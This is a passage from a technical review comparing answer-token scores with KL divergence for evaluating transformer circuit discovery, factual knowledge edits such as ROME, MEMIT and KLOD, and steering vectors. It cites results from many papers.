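| Subnetwork probing | Indirect object | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Subnetwork probing | Later year | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Subnetwork probing | Docstring | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| Head importance | Indirect object | 0.789 | 0.836 |
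| Head importance | Later year | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Head importance | Docstring | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With ACDC, KL divergence did far better on two of the three tasks. On the third, the docstring task, the paper's text describes the task score as better, but its figures put KL divergence ahead by 0.01. The task score led there only when the researchers replaced removed activations with zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt (0.929 against 0.906). Both gaps are too small to favour either score.

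KL divergence was not better for every search method. Subnetwork probing, which gradually learns which components to keep, benefited from it only on the indirect-object task. Head importance, which ranks components by the estimated size of their effect, did slightly better with the task score on all three tasks. Because head importance uses absolute values, it ranks a component that harms the task as high as one that helps equally. ACDC with a task score treats these components very differently, which may explain why ACDC gained so much from KL divergence.

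Known circuits are also an imperfect standard. People found them by hand using answer-token scores, and probably included some unnecessary connections and missed some important ones. Relying on answer-token scores to find the circuits should have favoured those scores in the comparison, so ACDC's better recovery with KL divergence is more convincing.

### Harmful components and overshooting

When ACDC maximises the logit difference, it removes harmful connections because doing so improves the score. On the indirect-object task, this version did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at a threshold so low that it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some from heads outside the known circuit. At a higher threshold, it returned nine heads, all from the known circuit, but none were negative name movers.

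Removing harmful components produces circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Some of the smaller circuits in these experiments had logit differences above 15 on the indirect-object task, compared with 4.11 for GPT-2 small.

The ACDC researchers found that an obvious remedy, rewarding circuits for matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, was unstable. The search keeps a connection that raises the circuit's logit difference while that difference is below the model's, but once it is above, removing the same connection can improve the match. The circuit's logit difference could move above and below the model's within one run, so the result depended on the order in which the algorithm tested the connections.

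A circuit can also match the model's margin because its errors cancel. Suppose the helpful heads add 7 to the logit difference and the harmful heads subtract 3.5, so the model's margin is 3.5. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads has the same margin. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem, because such a circuit appears to recover the model's full performance.

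KL divergence only partly solves this. On a single prompt, the part of the divergence that concerns the two names depends only on their logit difference, so the cancellation would also prevent KL divergence from detecting the missing heads, unless they affected other tokens. KL divergence is more useful when averaging over many prompts. If the circuit overshoots the logit difference on some prompts and undershoots it on others, the average can still be correct, but the divergences are all positive, so they cannot cancel.

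A low divergence also does not guarantee that a circuit has the same margin as the model. On the docstring task, the full model had an average logit difference of 0.48. ACDC with KL divergence and a low threshold kept 258 connections, and the resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.33 nats and a logit difference of 0.58. With a higher threshold, ACDC kept 34 connections and the logit difference fell to −1.7, so on average the circuit gave wrong completions higher logits than the right one.

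The 34-connection circuit closely resembled the reference circuit that researchers had found by hand, which had 37 connections and a logit difference of −1.6. Neither circuit performed the task under this test. When ACDC used the logit difference instead, it kept 98 connections and reached a logit difference of 0.32 and a divergence of 0.67, both better than the reference circuit's scores. Part of that improvement may come from the 98-connection circuit's larger size.

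### Damage that looks like an effect

A patch that merely flattens the output of a corrupted run can raise the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. If the wrong answer has lost probability but the right one has not gained any, the patch may only have caused damage. Using only the probability of the right answer as the score avoids this problem, although it can miss harmful heads, as described above.

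Damage has the opposite effect in an ablation, which starts from a clean run. Flattening the output then reduces the margin, so a component can appear necessary for the task just because removing it disturbs the whole model. KL divergence does not solve this problem, because it rises with any disturbance. The researcher needs a comparison with something the component should not affect.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn while the model completed a repeated sequence of four words. On prompts that Huang had not used to choose the five most important heads, removing one of those heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads.

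Huang then measured how much the same five heads mattered for simple addition. They mattered more for copying, by 0.139 nats, but random groups of five heads showed a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws. When Huang repeated the experiment with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and that figure rose to 27%. The five heads clearly affect copying, but removing them could also disrupt the model more generally. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the selected heads did pass the same test against random groups.

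Accuracy would have been a poor measure in these experiments. GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions right, so its accuracy on them could not fall. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and many drops in its confidence would not have changed its answer. Log-probability changed on both tasks.

The same study found that an implementation error can matter more than the choice of score. A common way to try to remove a head is to set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer has mixed the contributions of all its heads. Huang compared this with removing the head's contribution before the mixing. The two methods produced sets of five heads with no overlap, and the effects measured by each method across all 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057).

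### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A circuit should reproduce what the model does even when the model is wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this by checking whether the circuit and the model chose the same answer from a fixed set of candidates, which for the indirect-object task were the two names. They counted agreement separately for prompts that GPT-2 small got right and prompts it got wrong.

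Of the four circuits tested, one was found by hand and three by algorithms that used KL divergence. When everything outside each circuit was replaced with average activations, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit found by hand recovered 95.6% of the model's average logit difference but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors, giving the right name in the remaining cases.

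Overshooting probably contributes to this. Circuits from the Edge Pruning algorithm had a logit difference 1.49 times the model's on the same normalised scale, although the algorithm had used KL divergence to match the model's output. When the researchers filled in activations from other individual prompts instead of average activations, the ratio was 1.00. KL divergence therefore discourages overshooting only under the conditions in which researchers measure the divergence. The manual circuit did not overshoot on average and still missed most errors, so overshooting can't be the only cause.

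One reason circuits agree less with the full model on its errors may be that the model often makes wrong choices by narrow margins. If a model splits its probability between two names 51 to 49 and a circuit splits it 49 to 51, their choices differ but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. An algorithm that minimises average divergence gains almost nothing by correcting such a flip. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The gap in agreement narrowed or disappeared on some multiple-choice tests, but it remained for every circuit on the indirect-object task.

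Errors were also rare on that task, at 225 of 26,000 prompts in one test set, so they hardly affected the average. When Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with half of the total weight on errors, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation either. On a test of science questions, Gemma-2 answered 38.4% of the examples used for the search incorrectly, but a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors.

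To find the source of the missing errors on the indirect-object task, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads omitted from the manual circuit and restored them at 63 combinations of head and token position. This raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, with a loss of only 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. Neither the average logit difference nor the average divergence had shown how much these heads mattered.

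Agreement among candidates is still an answer-token score, so it can reveal errors that an average divergence misses but cannot replace the divergence.

### When a different circuit means a different mechanism

Two scores can pick out different components and still support the same explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models of different sizes, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but each also worked on tokens from the other frequency groups. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

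Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also returned different connections. Circuits found with KL divergence and with the logit difference could therefore differ partly by chance. Comparing repeated runs under each score would show how much of the difference is due to the score. Testing both circuits on the same new prompts, with both scores, would show whether the circuits behave differently.

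The wording of the prompts can greatly change the circuit a study finds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matched singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no connections with those from the other. When two studies use different scores and find different circuits, the difference may therefore come from their prompts.

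Wu and colleagues use answer-token scores instead of KL divergence because of numerical problems with the latter. They measure how much a circuit's score changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, divide that by the full model's change, and count any departure from 1 as a fault. This penalises overshooting without requiring the full distribution, but the ratio becomes unstable when the model's own change is small. If the model's probability difference changes by 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.08, the ratio is 4, although the two changes differ by only 0.06. Wu and colleagues attribute many extreme scores on individual sentences to this scaling rather than to a serious failure of the circuit.

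*Beyond Patching* runs the same search method with a task score and with KL divergence, but judges both rankings by how much the ranked heads affect the task score. This tests whether KL divergence finds the heads that drive the answer, but not whether those heads reproduce the rest of the output, which is the main reason to search with KL divergence.

### One score to find components, another to test the circuit

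The logit difference is better for finding which components drive the choice between two answers. It ignores contributions that favour both answers equally, picks up small effects, and can detect a harmful head even when the right answer is already improbable. KL divergence is better for testing whether a circuit reproduces the model, because it covers the whole vocabulary and does not reward a circuit for favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does. The model's errors still need a separate check, and a circuit that matches the model on average may fail on particular prompts.

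*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) combines the two scores. It trains a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small until only a compact circuit remains. For most behaviours, an answer-token score first selects the 3,000 most important of about 32,000 connections. The program then removes connections from this shortlist according to KL divergence.

Khadka divides the circuit's divergence from the model by the divergence that results from cutting every connection, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect circuit scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. This scale makes different behaviours easier to compare, but the score alone doesn't show the size of the remaining error. A divergence of 0.1 nats gives a score of 0.90 if cutting every connection causes a divergence of 1 nat, and 0.98 if it causes a divergence of 5 nats.

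The shortlist also limits what the program can achieve. With all 3,000 connections included, the score was 0.93 to 0.99 on versions of the indirect-object task but only 0.85 to 0.92 on docstrings. Some of the shortfall may come from the limit of 3,000, and some may come from leaving out connections that affect the rest of the distribution but contribute little to the margin between the answers. Using KL divergence later cannot restore connections that the answer-token score has already excluded.

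## Does an edit that looks contained on two tokens stay contained across the vocabulary?

An edit that looks contained on two tokens often changes other parts of the distribution. The usual containment test checks whether the old answer still scores higher than the new one on prompts about neighbouring facts. Liu and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this score fell by less than 2 points, but the most probable token changed on 23% of the prompts. Divergence over the whole vocabulary detects such changes. At the position of the edited answer, however, it also counts the intended change, so researchers need to exclude the new answer from the calculation at that position.

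### Neighbouring facts

CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. Each comes with prompts about similar subjects, and the edit should not change the model's answers to them. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Its accompanying prompts are about other native French speakers, for example "The native language of Montesquieu is".

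The neighbourhood score is the fraction of these prompts on which the edited model gives "French" a higher probability than "English". An edit that makes "Latin" the most probable answer for Montesquieu can still pass this test, as long as "French" remains more probable than "English".

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) proposed a second measure, neighbourhood KL. It is the KL divergence from the unedited model's next-token distribution to the edited model's, averaged over the same prompts.

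The motivating example was a ROME edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). After the edit, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also raised the logits of related words such as "Vatican". The neighbourhood score can miss both effects, because the standard prompts do not mention the Louvre and the score compares only "Paris" with "Rome".

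Whether a higher logit for "Vatican" counts as damage depends on the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), an early version of the paper that introduced ROME, describes an edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model's output put the tower right across from the Vatican, which would make sense if the new fact were true. After a prompt about Obama's birthplace, a higher logit for "Vatican" would be an off-target effect. KL divergence does not distinguish the two cases, so experimenters need to measure it on prompts where the edit should change nothing.

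### Harder prompts or a better measure?

To expose side effects like the one with Obama, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt. The model now reads, for example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They made one edit at a time with each of three methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers instead of one) and FT-L (which fine-tunes one layer while limiting how far each weight can move). The table gives the results for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), with KL values in millionths, as printed in the paper.

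| Method | Score, standard prompts | Score, edit prepended | KL, standard prompts | KL, edit prepended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | | |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9.9 |

ROME's score falls from 0.79 to 0.33 when the edited statement comes first in the prompt, but only part of that fall is a side effect of the edit. The unedited model's score also falls by 0.20, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, such as "English". Relative to the unedited model, ROME's shortfall grows from 0.04 to 0.30, MEMIT's from 0.01 to 0.23 and FT-L's from 0.04 to 0.09. The harder prompts therefore expose side effects of ROME and MEMIT, but these are smaller than the falls in their raw scores.

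The best method also changes, from MEMIT on the standard prompts to FT-L on the harder ones. This is due to the prompts rather than the new measure, since the neighbourhood score and neighbourhood KL agree on the best method for each set of prompts. Across the three models in the study, they disagree only once, on GPT-2 XL with the edit prepended. There, FT-L has the better neighbourhood score (0.38 against 0.32 for MEMIT), but MEMIT has a slightly lower KL.

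KL divergence is still useful because it compares two models on the same prompt, which removes much of the effect of prompt difficulty. On the harder prompts, the unedited GPT-2 medium's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46, almost as much as the FT-L-edited model's, which fell from 0.52 to 0.21. The edited model's drop could be mistaken for a serious side effect if viewed alone, but the KL divergence was the same on both sets of prompts.

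Methods with nearly equal scores also differed in KL divergence. On the standard prompts, GPT-2 XL scored 0.76 after ROME and 0.77 after MEMIT, but its KL divergence was about five times as large after ROME.

FT-L does well on the harder prompts, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that it does worse than ROME and MEMIT when someone rephrases the edited fact. A method that changes little will tend to look well contained, so containment scores need to be read alongside edit success.

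### Divergences too small to be sums

The printed KL values cannot be sums over the vocabulary, although the paper's formula defines them that way. With the edit prepended to the prompt, the unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a probability that was on average 0.11 higher than that of the edit's new answer. After ROME, it was 0.12 lower. Changing the gap between two tokens by 0.23 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.115. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of that distance, so the average KL divergence must be at least 0.026 nats, but the printed value is 0.000018.

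The numbers would make sense if the calculation had averaged the terms over the vocabulary instead of summing them. Multiplying 0.000018 by about 50,000 tokens gives 0.9 nats, a plausible size for a change this large. In that case, comparisons between methods on the same model are still valid because the vocabulary size is the same, but comparisons with KL values from other studies are not.

### Why a comparison of two answers saturates

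A two-candidate test records a failure only when the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.60 and "English" 0.01 after the prompt about Montesquieu. If the edit lowers "French" to 0.02 and spreads the lost probability over words other than "English", the model still passes because "French" remains more likely than "English". Many edits that disturb unrelated facts will therefore get nearly the same high score.

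Accuracy against reference answers also cannot show whether an edit preserved the model's answer when the unedited model already disagreed with the reference. Liu and colleagues sampled 2,000 containment questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, and used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare the unedited Llama model's replies with the reference answers. GPT-5-nano judged that they agreed on only 33% of the questions.

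On CounterFact, 51% of the replies agreed with the reference. Among the rest, the unedited model still gave the reference answer a higher probability than the alternative in 81.2% of cases. Most of these questions therefore count as preserved knowledge even though the model's answer would have differed from the reference.

Requiring an exact match makes the test too strict instead. Even on the ZsRE questions where the judge found agreement, only 0.5% of the unedited model's replies matched the reference word for word. For example, "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

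Editing can raise these scores. On ZsRE questions that the edits should not have affected, editing raised exact-match accuracy from 0.2% to 5.2%, and the share of answer tokens that the model ranked first under teacher forcing from 38.5% to 43.4%. A containment score should be highest for the unedited model, so these increases reflect something other than preservation. Training on short answers may have made the model more likely to answer in the dataset's style.

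### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues use KL divergence as a baseline and add top-k overlap, which is easier to interpret. This overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens before the edit that remain among the k most probable after it. With k = 1, it is the percentage of prompts on which the top token stays the same.

Top-k overlap does not depend on the order or probabilities of the tokens within the top k. In the toy distribution from the indirect-object task, halving the probability of both names changes the most probable token from "Mary" to "the", so top-1 overlap is zero. The three most probable tokens are still "Mary", "the" and "them", so top-3 overlap is 100%. Using several values of k makes a change less likely to go unnoticed.

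Liu and colleagues also calculated this overlap as they weakened MEMIT's preservation term in steps, by a factor of 10,000 overall. This term protects unrelated knowledge by penalizing changes in the model's activations for a sample of other inputs. On CounterFact, top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1% and top-10 overlap from 93.7% to 70.8%. On ZsRE, top-1 overlap fell from 82.6% to 29.4% while KL divergence rose from 0.046 to 1.032. Token accuracy under teacher forcing stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, and was higher with the weakest preservation term than with the strongest.

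The two-candidate score was better at ordering the settings than at showing how far apart they were. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.87 between this score and the size of the changes in the model's activations. The only pair in the wrong order was the unedited model and the most lightly changed one. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation was 1.00 and the score fell by 17.3 points, so a two-candidate test does not always saturate.

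KL divergence tracked the changes perfectly in most of these experiments, but for Qwen on ZsRE its correlation was 0.73. In that case, the divergence peaked at 5.02 nats, then fell to 4.76 at the weakest setting, while top-1 overlap kept falling.

These correlations show that KL and top-k overlap are sensitive to change, but not that the changes are harmful. The preservation term limits how far activations move, so measures of change in the output should correlate with its strength. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the term's strength does not fully determine how much knowledge survives. KL and top-k overlap also cover only the first token after the question.

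### Similar scores, different amounts of change

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods. The table shows results for five of them after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last three columns are for neighbouring facts.

| Method | Edit success | Old answer beats new | KL divergence (nats) | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
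| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 0.09 | 97.7% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 71.2% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 1.15 | 61.2% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 5.62 | 2.6% |

By the two-candidate score, WISE and PMET are almost equally well contained. But PMET changed the top token on 38.8% of the prompts and WISE on only 2.3%. WISE's score is 5.9 points below the unedited model's, a larger drop than its changed top tokens can explain. In the rest of the cases that lowered the score, the new answer must have overtaken the old one while a third token stayed on top. A two-candidate score can therefore overstate damage as well as understate it. WISE's edits also had a success rate of only 18% in this test, so much of its containment comes from having changed very little.

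On ZsRE, which has no second candidate, researchers usually measure token accuracy under teacher forcing instead. AdaEdit, another of the ten methods, had the highest accuracy at 48.0%, but it left the top token unchanged on only 13.8% of the questions. MEMIT had an accuracy of 43.3% and left the top token unchanged on 46.0%. Choosing between them by token accuracy would favour AdaEdit, even though it changed the model far more.

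### Leaving the new answer out of the divergence

An edit must raise the new answer's probability on the edited prompt, and full KL divergence counts that increase as drift. Suppose that after "The Louvre is in", a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.01 and "Paris" 0.70. An edit raises "Rome" to 0.85 and scales every other token down by the same factor. The full KL divergence is 1.82 nats, even though the other tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

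Jeong and colleagues therefore use non-target KL. They remove the new answer from both distributions, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and calculate the divergence between the results. This divergence is zero in the example. In the three-term split, it is the unweighted divergence outside an answer set that contains only the new answer.

Their method, KLOD, uses this measure as part of its training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the new answer. It can do so by raising the answer's logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens, and nothing in the objective protects the relative probabilities of those other tokens. It also keeps rewarding a higher probability when the answer is already almost certain. KLOD minimises

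max(0, log(0.85 / 0.15) − log[q / (1 − q)]) + 0.6 · D(non-target) + 1.2 · D(prompt)

where q is the edited model's probability for the new answer. The first term falls to zero once q reaches 0.85. The second is the non-target KL at the answer positions, and the third is the full KL at the prompt positions. All three are averages over their positions, and both divergences run from the unedited model to the edited one.

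At a prompt position, the next token still belongs to the prompt. In "The Louvre is in Rome", for example, the model predicts "is" after "Louvre" and "in" after "is". The answer position comes after "in", where the next token should be "Rome". An answer of several tokens has several answer positions. KLOD can use the full divergence at prompt positions because the edit is not supposed to raise any token's probability there.

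### Equal success, unequal drift

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of several methods. LocFT-BF is the closest comparison because it fine-tunes the same layer with ordinary cross-entropy. OVERTONE modifies cross-entropy to limit overfitting to individual answer tokens. UltraEdit calculates weight changes directly, without training. The table shows results on the edited prompts, with divergences in nats.

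| Method | Edit success | KL at prompt positions | Full KL at answer | Non-target KL at answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.42% | 16.60 | 14.31 | 14.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33% | 3.78 | 8.42 | 5.60 |
| UltraEdit | 35.85% | 3.47 | 4.96 | 4.65 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77% | 2.70 | 15.94 | 8.97 |
| OVERTONE | 99.80% | 2.64 | 15.27 | 8.68 |
| KLOD | 99.70% | 0.03 | 4.94 | 0.15 |

LocFT-BF and KLOD both succeed on about 99.7% of edits, but their non-target divergences are 8.97 and 0.15, respectively. Measuring only success on the new answer would miss this difference, which also appears at the prompt positions (2.70 for LocFT-BF and 0.03 for KLOD).

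UltraEdit and KLOD have almost the same full KL at the answer, 4.96 and 4.94, but for opposite reasons. Full KL minus non-target KL is a lower bound on the part that comes from the change in the new answer's own probability. This bound is 4.8 nats for KLOD, so nearly all of its divergence is the intended change, and 0.31 nats for UltraEdit. If the new answers' probabilities started close to zero, as most did in this dataset, they ended at very roughly 0.99 for KLOD and 0.27 for UltraEdit, which is consistent with the two methods' success rates. Ranking edits by full KL would therefore place a successful, well-contained edit about level with a mostly failed one that had large side effects.

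KLOD's low non-target KL on the edited prompts is partly expected because the method trains on that quantity, so its results on other prompts are stronger evidence. On rephrased versions of the edited prompts, non-target KL was 0.58 for KLOD and 8.12 for LocFT-BF. KLOD also left few prompts badly disturbed. Over edited and rephrased prompts together, its 99th percentile was 3.12, below LocFT-BF's median of 8.37. Still, a divergence of 3.12 nats among tokens that should have stayed the same means that some edits were not contained.

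An ablation of the training objective shows that the choice of divergence affects the edited model as well as its evaluation. Without the prompt term, KLOD left 41.30% of top tokens unchanged on facts it should have preserved. Replacing non-target KL with full KL at the answer positions reduced that figure to 32.90%, with edit success still above 99%. Full KL pulls the new answer's probability back towards its old value, while the first term of the objective pushes it up.

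### Facts that should not have changed

For facts outside the edit, Jeong and colleagues report top-1 overlap under teacher forcing, which is how often the most probable token at each answer position is the same as before editing, rather than a two-candidate test. The table also includes success on rephrased versions of the edited prompts, since a method can preserve other facts by making its edits too narrow.

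| Method | Top token unchanged | KL at prompt positions | KL at answer | Success when rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00% | 15.14 | 13.91 | 3.73% |
| AlphaEdit | 15.80% | 3.54 | 4.81 | 59.40% |
| UltraEdit | 6.38% | 3.22 | 4.52 | 18.80% |
| LocFT-BF | 1.87% | 2.48 | 10.14 | 55.83% |
| OVERTONE | 1.83% | 2.38 | 9.73 | 58.12% |
| KLOD | 44.75% | 0.14 | 1.13 | 47.37% |

KLOD preserved far more than the other methods, but it still changed the top token at more than half of the positions on CounterFact. The new answer from the corresponding edit became the top token at 12.02% of all positions, and some other token did at 43.23%. On ZsRE, the figures were 0.05% and 13.48%. Checking only for the new answer in the wrong place would therefore miss more than three quarters of the changes on CounterFact and almost all of them on ZsRE.

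General benchmarks also failed to detect much of the drift. Averaged over five tests, including mathematics, general knowledge and translation, the unedited model scored 62.11, UltraEdit 60.80 and KLOD 60.77. UltraEdit matched KLOD even though it had changed 94% of the top tokens on facts it should have preserved. LocFT-BF fell to 41.92 after the CounterFact edits but stayed at 62.10 after 3,000 ZsRE edits, even though the ZsRE edits changed almost half of the top tokens on the containment questions. So large divergence on factual prompts does not necessarily mean a general loss of ability.

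Divergence also depends heavily on how researchers apply the edits. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch and measured a divergence of 0.63 nats on preserved CounterFact prompts. Jeong and colleagues, also using AlphaEdit, applied 3,000 edits to the same model in successive batches of 100 and measured 4.81 nats. The two studies may differ in other settings as well, but a divergence reported for AlphaEdit is hard to interpret without the number of edits and the batch size.

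### What containment costs

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact, KLOD's edits succeeded on 47.37% of rephrased prompts, compared with 55.83% for LocFT-BF and 58.12% for OVERTONE. The gap remained when Jeong and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. When the edited models generated text freely, they gave the exact new answer to 48.0% of rephrased prompts with KLOD and 53.0% with LocFT-BF.

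The preservation terms seem to cause most of this loss. Removing both raised success on rephrased prompts to 61.73%, but left only 2.02% of top tokens unchanged on preserved facts. Raising the probability threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 gave a compromise, with 62.35% success on rephrased prompts and 19.48% of top tokens unchanged. At that setting, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both measures.

The trade-off varies between models and datasets. On ZsRE, KLOD scored only 2.4 points lower than LocFT-BF on rephrased prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CounterFact, it scored 12.9 points higher, at 68.10%, and preserved more top tokens (29.45% against 8.13%). On the same model, however, UltraEdit had a lower non-target KL on rephrased prompts (1.22 against KLOD's 1.51).

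### Which tokens should be left out?

Non-target KL excludes the new answer but not the old one, so it can count a sensible edit as drift. Suppose the Louvre edit raises "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.60, lowers "Paris" from 0.70 to 0.11, and leaves every other token's probability unchanged. Most people would call this edit contained, but its non-target KL is 0.40 nats because "Paris" has a smaller share of the probability that remains after excluding "Rome". Excluding both cities would bring the divergence to zero.

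KLOD's objective therefore favours edits that keep "Paris" as the leading alternative to "Rome". That may be reasonable when the aim is to disturb the model as little as possible, but a model that had simply learned that the Louvre was in Rome would behave differently. The same problem arises with "Italy", which could also follow "The Louvre is in" and should become more probable if the edit is consistent. That increase counts as damage under non-target KL, as would a higher probability for "Vatican" under neighbourhood KL, even on a prompt where it belonged. Before calculating the divergence, researchers who want to allow for such consequences have to decide which tokens may change.

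## What do answer-token scores miss about steering?

Answer-token scores show whether a steering vector shifts a model's choice between two listed options. They do not show whether the model will behave the same way when it writes its own answer, or what else the vector changes. Judging the model's written answers and measuring KL divergence can provide some of this information, but the results depend on the prompts and on how strongly researchers steer.

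### Steerability

The usual test is a question with two options, one of which matches the behaviour the researchers want to strengthen. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran this test on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They made the steering vectors by contrastive activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations at the answer token with the matching option and with the other option, then averages it over many questions. They randomised which letter stood for the matching option so that the vector would not simply represent "A" as opposed to "B".

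They then multiplied the vector by seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and added it to the model's activations on new questions. At each strength, they recorded the logit difference between the matching option and the other one. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against strength. A slope of 2 means raising the strength by 1 adds 2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the matching option by about 7.4. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this measure.

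The slope separates the effect of steering from the model's initial preference, because a model that already favours the matching option starts with a higher logit difference but not necessarily a steeper slope. However, the slope can miss a reversal in the effect, since a vector that raises the logit difference at moderate strength and lowers it at high strength could have the same slope as one that does nothing.

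When Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each question separately, it varied widely within every dataset. On several datasets, the vector shifted the scores for almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. The average slope doesn't show this variation, because a vector with a slope of 4 on half of the questions and −1 on the rest has the same average as one with a slope of 1.5 on all of them.

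Some of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the models were easier to steer towards the matching option when its letter was "A", and on others when it was "B". They were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These biases remained even though the training questions were balanced, so the slope partly measures how a vector affects particular letters and words.

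Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 two-option datasets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and also when the vector clearly separated the activations for matching and non-matching answers. Braun also built vectors from seven types of training prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, so vectors with similar scores may still have different side effects.

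### From listed options to written answers

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that success on listed options may not carry over to open-ended answers. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to let people change it, while instructing it in the system prompt never to allow this. When they asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone and listed two options, the model chose "Yes". When they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is one sampled reply in each format, so it shows that the two formats can give conflicting results but not how often they do.

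Their second example shows that an effect can also be missed in the generated text. They steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter", as if steering had failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so the model could just as easily have produced "immediate". Before steering, "latter" had a probability of 0.307 and "immediate" was not among the ten most probable tokens.

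The conclusion here depends on which answer tokens are scored. The probability of "latter" rose, which on its own would suggest that the model had become more farsighted. But the logit difference between "latter" and "immediate" fell by at least 4.3, which correctly shows a large shift towards the short-term answer. KL divergence would also detect a large change, of at least 1.3 nats given the published probabilities, but it would not show that the change was towards myopia.

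Pres and colleagues propose scoring whole continuations instead. For each behaviour, they took 50 open-ended prompts, had GPT-4 write one continuation that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it for each prompt, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each continuation. Steering with the myopia vector made both kinds less likely. On the quarter of examples where the unsteered model was least inclined towards the target behaviour, the normalised log-likelihood fell by 0.02 for matching continuations and by 0.05 for opposing ones. The margin between them therefore grew by 0.03, which would look like successful steering if the paper had reported only the margin.

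This method still covers only two continuations per prompt, so it can show that both lost probability but not which others gained it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully account for the next-token distribution, and that GPT-4's continuations may be unlike anything Llama would generate.

### Does the ranking of methods carry over?

Some evidence suggests that multiple-choice tests can identify better ways of building steering vectors. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, first with multiple-choice questions and then with open-ended ones. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for how well they matched the behaviour.

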